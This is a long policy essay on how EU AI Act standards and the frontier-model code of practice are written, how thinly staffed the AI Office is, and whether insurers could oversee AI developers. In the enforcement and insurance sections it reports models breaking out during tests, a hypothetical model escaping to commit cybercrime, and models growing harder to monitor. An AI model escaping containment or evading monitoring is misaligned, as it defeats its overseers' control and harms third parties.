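The European Union already has a binding law on frontier AI and a public regulator that can punish developers, both of which the American bills would create. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the Act states most of its duties broadly and leaves the detail to others. Private committees write the standards for products such as hiring software, and outside experts, in close contact with developers, wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most frontier developers have signed.

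### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and running parts of medical devices. Among other things, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the company must check its data for bias. "Appropriate" is too vague for an engineer to build to, so someone has to decide which tests to run and how to record the results. The EU has left such decisions to standards bodies since the 1980s for products such as toys and lifts.

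For AI, the process has four steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request. It did so in May 2023, to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations made up of the national standards bodies of 34 countries.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. The national bodies send experts to it, comment on the drafts and vote on the result.
3. The Commission checks whether each finished standard reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. It is then a harmonised standard with legal effect.
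4. A company that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities have to assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

The standards are voluntary, but most companies will probably treat them as binding, because a company that doesn't use them must prove in some other way that it complies. For example, the developer of certain biometric systems may assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards, but otherwise must use an outside assessor. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

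### Late standards and a later law

The standards were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April that they would slip into 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the standards bodies' limited resources and tight timetable, and partly to the fact that some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work. He adds that JTC 21 had to reach consensus despite being one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

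In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The associations also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. This objection is serious because the committee is private and unelected, so its legitimacy depends mainly on broad agreement.

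The Commission announced the first citation of a harmonised standard on 19 October 2026, more than three years after its request. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for high-risk systems, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. It deals with how a company organises and documents its work, which is an easier subject for a committee than how accurate a system must be.

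By then the EU had postponed the law's high-risk rules to allow more time for the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the rules and tie their start to the readiness of standards. The final version took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports, six days before most of those rules would have applied. It moved the date for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to let companies see the standards before the duties began.

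The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if standards are late or do not protect fundamental rights well enough, and these carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. This is an almost textbook shadow of hierarchy, and when the delay became public, a Commission spokesman mentioned "temporary alternative solutions". The EU postponed the rules instead, partly because the committee was late and partly because of fears about European competitiveness. The threat to take over the drafting was never very credible, since the Commission had turned to the standards bodies partly because it lacked the specialists to do the work.

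### Who can afford a seat

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) that 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 percent for civil society. The companies included Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. Headcounts are a rough measure of influence, because national bodies cast the formal votes and a consultant may represent nobody in particular. Still, the experts at the drafting meetings write the text that the national bodies vote on.

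Committee work takes time, and the committee does not pay for it. Suppose an expert gives one day a week for three years, or about 135 working days. At €600 a day, that costs the employer about €81,000 before travel. A large technology company can send several people, while a disability charity or a ten-person start-up would struggle to send one. EU law requires the standards bodies to involve consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses, and the EU subsidises some of their organisations, but these groups cannot vote on the final text.

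Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. According to an account published by the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, anyone who wanted a clear picture needed access to committee meetings or had to piece together minutes and draft work programmes. This has improved as drafts have gone out for public comment. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, took up a complaint about the process. On 27 November 2026 it asked the Commission to make the drafting more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but it cannot force the Commission to agree.

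Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's book *The New Global Rulers* (2011) gives the best-known explanation of who wins in such bodies. International technical standards create winners and losers because a company whose existing practice becomes the standard changes nothing, while its rivals have to redesign their products. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe and found that success depended not only on market size and technical skill but also on learning of proposals early and speaking through one well-organised national body. European firms had this advantage in product standards, since each country has a single recognised body that feeds into the international ones. American firms, whose country has many competing standards organisations, often heard of proposals late and had no single voice.

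For AI standards, the theory would predict an advantage for European companies, because the same national bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC. But an American company with a European subsidiary can send its staff to a national committee, and the largest have done so. The theory was also based on companies, so it explains less about people who do not sell anything. It still suggests that they are at a disadvantage, because a rights group that first reads a draft at the public comment stage sees it after the important choices have been made.

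### Equality as an engineering question

Standards for lifts and toys mostly cover engineering questions, such as how much weight a cable must hold. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including equality and privacy. In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of its real rule-making would take place in standards bodies with little experience of such rights.

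Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that picks exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but it passes 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. If a standard required equal pass rates, the tool could pass 40 of each, but it would have to reject ten qualified men and pass ten unqualified women. If the standard required equal error rates, the gap in pass rates would remain, even if it came from earlier discrimination in who received training. Measurement cannot settle which rule is fairer. Legislatures and courts normally decide such questions after hearing from the people affected.

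A committee can avoid choosing a measure of fairness by telling each company to select its own and document its reasons. The company may still receive the presumption of conformity.

### Two rulings from the EU's highest court

The EU Court of Justice has made it harder to describe harmonised standards as private documents. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the floors, and the builder sued after paying for the repairs. The case depended partly on a European standard for such stone. In 2016 the Court ruled that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It reasoned that although a private body drafts the standard, the Commission requests it, supervises the work and gives it legal effect by citing it.

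The second case concerned public access to standards. Standards bodies sell their texts, and the Commission had refused to give two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. In March 2024 the Court annulled that refusal. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a standard.

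Both rulings help someone who wants to contest an AI standard. A rejected job applicant could ask the Commission for the standard that the employer's software supplier followed, and a national court could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret it. But neither ruling gives the applicant a say in the drafting or makes the committee's debates public. The James Elliott judgment also left it unclear how far the Court would go in striking down a standard that engineers found satisfactory but that didn't adequately protect a fundamental right.

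### The case for the standards bodies

Defenders reply that leaving the rules to officials would be worse, because an official who has never built a hiring tool would write rules that are easy to evade or impossible to follow. The standards bodies can bring together well over a hundred specialists, paid by their employers, and can revise a standard without reopening the Act. The Commission starts the process and decides whether to cite the resulting standard, so elected governments and the European Parliament can hold it responsible. Both can also object formally to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

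The argument from expertise is convincing for test methods, data formats and record-keeping. It is much weaker for questions like the one about equal pass rates, where an engineer from Microsoft has no more authority than a nurse or a judge. The Commission must also be able to use its power to reject a standard. Doing so after three years of drafting leaves companies with nothing to follow, so officials will be under pressure to accept a mediocre text, and they need their own specialists to identify its flaws. It would be better for the Commission to settle the questions about rights after a public consultation, before the committee starts, and leave the measurement methods to the engineers.

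### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Many AI companies already advertise a certificate for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international bodies published in December 2023. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025. A private certifier checks whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, in which the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

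The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no maximum level of risk or minimum score for a model, and the organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. The certificate also does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. European drafters wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, because an organisation can manage AI well for its own goals without meeting the Act's requirements for protecting the people a product affects. A certificate still gives customers some evidence that a company has management procedures and follows them, since a company with no record of who approved a model would have trouble getting one.

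### Who wrote the code for frontier models

The committee is currently working on standards for high-risk systems, and the EU has not yet cited any standard for general-purpose models. Until a standard exists, the Act provides for a code of practice that developers can rely on to demonstrate compliance, although the code does not give the full presumption of conformity.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, mostly academics and including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They worked from September 2024 to July 2025, published three drafts, and took comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers, authors' groups and charities. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave developers privileged access. The experts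 needed to learn how developers test their models, which few other people knew, but the Office could have published full minutes of those meetings.

Some of the code's requirements narrowed during drafting. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that every developer of the largest models had to assess. By the third draft, it was among the further risks that developers only had to consider. The code nevertheless had more input legitimacy than the standards, because anyone could read each draft for free while it could still change, and the people who wrote the drafts did not work for the companies.

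### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois.

A developer that signs the chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets in advance the level of each risk it will accept, tests the model, and goes ahead only if the results are within those limits with a margin for error. It then sends the Office a report on the model, normally before release. Independent outside evaluators must also test the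 model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. After a serious incident, the developer must send a first report within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Commitment 8 of the chapter covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee would oversee the risk, the managers who build the model would own it, a risk officer would advise and monitor them, and internal auditors would check that these arrangements work. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The layers of responsibility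 resemble those in the White House accord, whose signatories promised to write their own standards, but under the code the developer has to describe its layers to a regulator.

Under the code, as under Anthropic's policy and the Illinois act, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. But the developer must justify the limits it sets to the AI Office, which sees the full framework and model report. Illinois officials have no explicit right to see that much.

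### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In May 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) still described Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

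Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the code. It has to show in its own way that it meets the same duties, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. Meta did sign the White House accord, which has no penalties. One company's choices are weak evidence, but they fit the prediction that developers prefer unenforceable commitments.

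The London think tank Chatham House calls the code a "highly contested and non-binding instrument" that is open to geopolitical pressure. This description is accurate but understates the force of the law behind the code. A signatory that ignored the code would lose its easiest way to show compliance, and the Commission could still fine it for breaking the Act.

### What the AI Office can do, and with how many people

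The Office gained three main powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers can offer commitments during talks with the Office, and the Commission can make these legally binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

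The AI Office has these powers, which CAISI lacks over American developers, but it is short of staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, adds that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The *New York Times* still put the safety unit at about 40 in late September, so the announcement does not seem to have doubled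 the unit's size. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing before the MAX crashes was about as large as the safety unit.

The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but hiring them will be hard. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British testing institute started with. It also reports that at least two Office staff moved to that institute in 2025. The maximum fine on Alphabet would be nearly 200 times the Office's budget.

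The 2026 amendments also added to the Office's workload by making it responsible for AI products that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It again relies on outsiders to help with the work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The panel is a better source of outside help than an auditor the developer pays, because the Commission appoints its members.

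### The first uses of the powers

The Office moved fairly quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. More than 30 companies had received one by 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

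In October the Office began looking into the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and in November it asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not yet fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

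A formal case could fail because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That view has a reasonable basis, since both companies sell models in the EU and signed a code that calls for managing risk throughout a model's development. But if the exemption applies, Europe's regulator will have little power over models that stay inside a company.

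Even a successful case may be slow. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. A case about the break-ins that took as long would end around the end of 2028, several generations of models later. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has already said that enforcement of the AI Act is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Commission's leaders also worry that stricter regulation could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries do not follow. Earlier EU fines on American technology companies have angered Trump.

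In an open letter to EU leaders, several research groups, members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask for the full range of enforcement powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. If a developer reports that its model failed in all 50 attempts at a cyberattack, the Office now has the legal right to obtain the model and test it. But it has about 40 people to cover every developer and all four of the code's main risks, so it can check only a few of the claims it receives.

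## Insurers as overseers of AI developers

Insurers could pay for checks on AI developers that Europe's understaffed AI Office cannot carry out, because they have a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. They have paid for checks on cars and nuclear plants, but many are rewriting ordinary business policies to exclude AI.

### How an insurer can regulate

A liability insurer charges a customer a yearly premium and, in return, pays people the customer has harmed, up to a limit. Before selling a policy, the insurer estimates how likely a claim is, and it can charge a safer customer less. It can also set conditions. Some cyber insurers, for instance, cover a company only if its staff need more than a password to log in. The insurer can send inspectors, refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms, and turn away the worst risks. Because it sees claims from many companies, it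 can use one customer's accident to warn the others.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers made people safer. American car insurers jointly funded a research institute, developed crash tests long before the federal highway safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30 percent safer.

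But insurance also makes people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard, and Trout cites strong evidence of it among insured drivers.

Liability insurers can also save money without preventing any harm. According to research that Trout cites, cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches from becoming public, and insurers against workplace claims have mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits. An AI insurer could likewise advise a developer not to write down what its tests found. Trout recommends strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, because lawyers then have less to argue about and prevention becomes the better investment.

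### When insurance reduces harm

Trout proposes asking two questions. The first is whether something already makes companies take too little care. If nothing does, insurance has nothing to correct and can only add moral hazard. The second is whether insurers will do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

Who gets hurt matters a great deal for the first step. If a coding model keeps deleting its customers' files, the customers leave, so competition already pushes the developer to fix it. Competition does much less to protect people who aren't customers, because they can't take their business elsewhere. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes, which resembles the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Rare disasters are also easy to neglect, since most managers will have changed jobs before one happens.

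Studies of pollution insurance fit this argument. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but with small, frequent pollution it helped only slightly at best and sometimes made things worse.

Trout gives several reasons why frontier developers might do too little to prevent catastrophes. They are racing for market share, and their safety research also helps competitors who did not pay for it. A disaster at one company would hurt the whole industry's reputation, so that company would bear only part of the damage. Many founders are also overconfident. An insurer that covered several developers would not care which of them won the race, and it would benefit from safety research that all of them used.

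The second step depends on the insurance market. Insurers work hardest when they have a few large customers and specialise in one industry. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. The best-known successes nearly all involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Frontier AI has few developers, so mutuals could suit it well.

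Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear on its own, because overconfident founders buy too little cover and insurers avoid a fast-changing technology with almost no record of claims. Trout therefore recommends that governments require cover for catastrophes.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the paper. The paper's conclusions only partly suit the company. Trout sees little reason for governments to intervene in the market for smaller accidents, where AIUC does business, but a law requiring catastrophe cover would create demand for specialists.

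### A trillion-dollar accident at a $50 billion company

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. (These numbers are invented.) The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected liability is $50 million a year, or 5 percent of the expected harm.

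Suppose a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. But it would save the company only $25 million a year, so a company that looked only at its own losses would not buy it.

The table shows what compulsory cover would change, assuming that the company remains liable for any loss above the cover, the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss, and the insurer cuts the premium as soon as the company takes the precaution.

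| Compulsory cover | Money available to victims | Company's expected yearly cost | Share of expected harm | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $50 million | 5% | $25 million |
| $2 billion | $52 billion | $52 million | 5.2% | $26 million |
| $20 billion | $70 billion | $70 million | 7% | $35 million |
| $150 billion | $200 billion | $200 million | 20% | $100 million |
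| $950 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 100% | $500 million |

The precaution pays for itself only once the cover reaches $150 billion. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, even by combining several policies. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to spare for all their customers' disasters, so nobody will sell a single developer $950 billion of cover. Trout recommends a policy of about $2 billion or more, but $2 billion of cover would hardly affect this company's incentives.

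Trout was surprised to reach a similar conclusion from real companies' finances in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid $20 billion, so limited assets were not their main problem. Insurance makes more difference for a small developer. If the company in the example were worth $1 billion, $20 billion of cover would raise its expected cost from $1 million a year to $21 million.

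For the largest developers, then, the case for insurance has to rest mainly on accidents that cost a few billion dollars. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance a year of causing $2 billion of harm, and one insurer covers them all. The insurer would expect to pay out $200 million a year. If inspections cut the risk by a quarter, the insurer would save $50 million a year, enough to pay for a very good inspection team.

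A perfectly rational developer would already spend the right amount on preventing an accident if it could afford to pay for all the harm. An insurer helps if the developer underestimates the danger, or if a safety measure is too expensive for one company but worthwhile for five together. It makes things worse if it charges the same premium whatever the developer does, because the developer then saves nothing by being careful.

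Measures that prevent $2 billion accidents may also prevent some trillion-dollar ones. Better monitoring of agents during tests would probably help prevent both, but an insurer worried mainly about claims from hacking might give little attention to biological weapons.

### Insurers are writing AI out of their policies

Most businesses have a general liability policy, which pays if, for example, a customer is injured on the premises. In November 2025 a trade association for insurance agents reported that Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising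 injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

Writing an exclusion does not mean that insurers use it. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. She expected many to adopt them soon, but nobody would know how many until customers renewed their policies. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

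Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risks, says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought separate AI cover (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She gains if insurers and their customers worry about this. In September, however, a think tank found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and that the market was split (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

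A policy that does not mention AI may still cover losses caused by AI, and courts tend to side with the customer when the wording is ambiguous. This is one reason insurers want explicit exclusions. In the 2010s, some insurers discovered that they had been covering cyberattacks under ordinary policies without charging for the risk.

Exclusions put pressure on a developer only if its customers react. A hospital that loses its AI cover might ask the developer to prove that the model is safe or promise to pay for its mistakes. But if the hospital keeps using the model as before, or never notices the change, the developer has no new reason to be careful and an injured patient may find it harder to get compensation.

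### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

A few companies now sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing. AIUC has raised $40 million to combine insurance with AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). AIUC prices the insurance for risks such as leaked data, invented answers, and users who trick an agent into ignoring its rules. Other specialists include Armilla and Testudo, and the large insurers Munich Re and Chubb also offer some AI cover.

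In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, launched a joint certification for AI systems and agents. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of report on how a company protects its customers' data (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

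Tying a certificate to insurance could fix part of what went wrong in Gujarat, where a pollution auditor could profit from a false report. An insurer that relies on a careless certificate has to pay the claims. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. The accountants who do the checking do not pay the claims, so someone still has to check their work.

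Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to offer more than a yearly certificate. It raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block harmful actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such monitoring suits software that changes every few weeks, but a company would have to let Harbor watch everything its agents do.

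Neely, a consultant, overstates the case in writing that "the premium becomes the audit" and that nobody can deploy an agent that nobody will insure. A high premium may show only that the insurer knows little about the product, and if Kenneally is right, most companies have not bought AI cover. As of 2025, the specialist policies that Trout reviewed covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers. A business can use AIUC-1 to choose a customer-service agent, but the certificate is little evidence that the underlying model could not help someone make a weapon.

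### How frontier developers are covered

Trout describes three kinds of policy that may protect a developer. Insurance against professional mistakes might pay if a coding agent introduces an expensive bug. General liability might pay if a physical product that uses the model injures someone, and some cyber policies might pay if an agent makes a data breach worse. In 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies held by developers or their customers to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but that may change as the exclusions spread.

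Existing policies provide less coverage for catastrophes. They almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a policy has a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total for a single breach, even if it leads to 50 lawsuits.

The largest companies also insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Alphabet and Microsoft have used them. A captive can save its parent money and help it meet a legal requirement to carry insurance, but it is a poor overseer because its managers work for the company they would have to inspect. If a captive refused to cover a new model, its parent would probably overrule it.

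Frontier developers therefore carry most of their catastrophic risk themselves. If an accident costs more than a developer owns, victims and taxpayers bear the rest.

### What a law could require

Trout compares two possible laws. The weaker one would make many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, but would let insurers exclude some risks and let companies insure themselves through captives. Insurers would compete to sell these policies but would exclude catastrophes and spend little on each customer. The largest developers would use their captives, so the law would hardly affect the companies it most needed to reach.

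The stronger law would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it did not own outright. The policy could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological, chemical and nuclear harm.

Such cover is hard to find. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of it for about 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. At 8 percent, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. Trout expects that insurers would probably offer no cover above about $500 million.

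The government would then have to help create an insurer. Trout suggests encouraging the developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies form a pool and sell the cover at a higher price. The threat of the pool is a shadow of hierarchy, and developers could estimate roughly what refusing would cost them. It would work only if they believed that legislators would create the pool.

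*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on LawAI's website, also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms. For catastrophes that nobody can insure, it proposes larger punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter. A court cannot collect $1 trillion after a disaster, but if a developer's carelessness caused $10 million of harm and could easily have caused far more, the court could add a penalty for the danger. This could change a developer's behaviour before a disaster, although it requires a smaller accident first and a judge who can estimate how bad that accident might have been.

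### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American model for a state backstop, meaning a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. Power companies had largely refused to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance. The Act placed legal responsibility for accidents on the plants' operators, required them to carry insurance, and had the government cover losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single company would have to pay for a whole accident.

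Congress later moved more of the risk to the industry. Under a 1975 amendment, if a major accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute. The government phased out its own promise to pay, partly because operators might take less care if they expected taxpayers to rescue them.

The pool does act as an overseer. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums to plants with poor engineering ratings. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index from INPO, the industry's own inspection body. These correlations are fairly good evidence that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

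The nuclear industry's history is weaker evidence that insurers made the plants safer. Operators had carried compulsory insurance for about two decades before the Three Mile Island accident. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership, only after it. Trout concludes that mutuals do better than investor-owned insurers. But fear of another accident could also explain the change, and one industry's history isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

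The history of nuclear power suggests that requiring AI developers to share the cost of one company's disaster after it happens would not be enough. Nuclear plant operators had been required to contribute since 1975, but that alone did not lead them to organise. Premiums that each developer pays in advance, and that rise when it takes more risk, would be harder to ignore.

A badly priced government backstop can do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism without charging them according to risk, and Trout cites evidence that this made insurers less careful. The federal oil spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a reckless one. To charge AI developers by risk, a government would need experts who could judge how risky each developer is.

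### Pricing a risk with no history

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are almost none for catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue, based on the record of cyber insurance, that insurers will struggle to tell which AI developers are safer. Insurers' cybersecurity checklists may not work for AI either. Kenneally reports that the standard precautions against cyberattacks did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents.

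Trout's best reply comes from nuclear power, where insurers also had very few accidents to learn from. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious reactor core damage about once in every 400 years of operation, whereas a report for the government had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This result is impressive, but it may reflect insurers' caution more than their knowledge, since they raise their prices when they are unsure. A reactor also changes much less over its lifetime than a developer's models do in a year.

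Insurers have done badly with dangers they did not foresee. Before September 2001, they usually covered terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. During the Covid pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for a pandemic, while insurers that covered businesses forced to close took heavy losses. Trout replies that governments and markets did not foresee these events either, and suggests that the law require AI insurers to search regularly for new threats. This would help because an insurer that knows a danger exists can at least price it cautiously.

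An insurer that cannot judge a developer's safeguards can still charge more when the developer has more users or works in riskier industries. Even this crude pricing might help, because the developer would pay something for expanding quickly. But its premium would not fall if it invested in better safeguards. To encourage that investment, the insurer would have to make specific precautions a condition of cover.

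Correlated losses are a separate problem that more data would not solve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never see more than 25. But if all the customers use the same model, one flaw could hit them all at once. With a 1 percent chance of that each year, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, which would take a century of premiums to save.

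Insurers can limit their losses by capping what they pay, sharing the risk in a pool or asking for a state backstop. They have so far managed the risk from cyberattacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, but cyber insurance stayed profitable that year, partly because policies had low limits and excluded many catastrophes. Compulsory AI insurance would have to cover such catastrophic losses.

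### Who the insurer answers to

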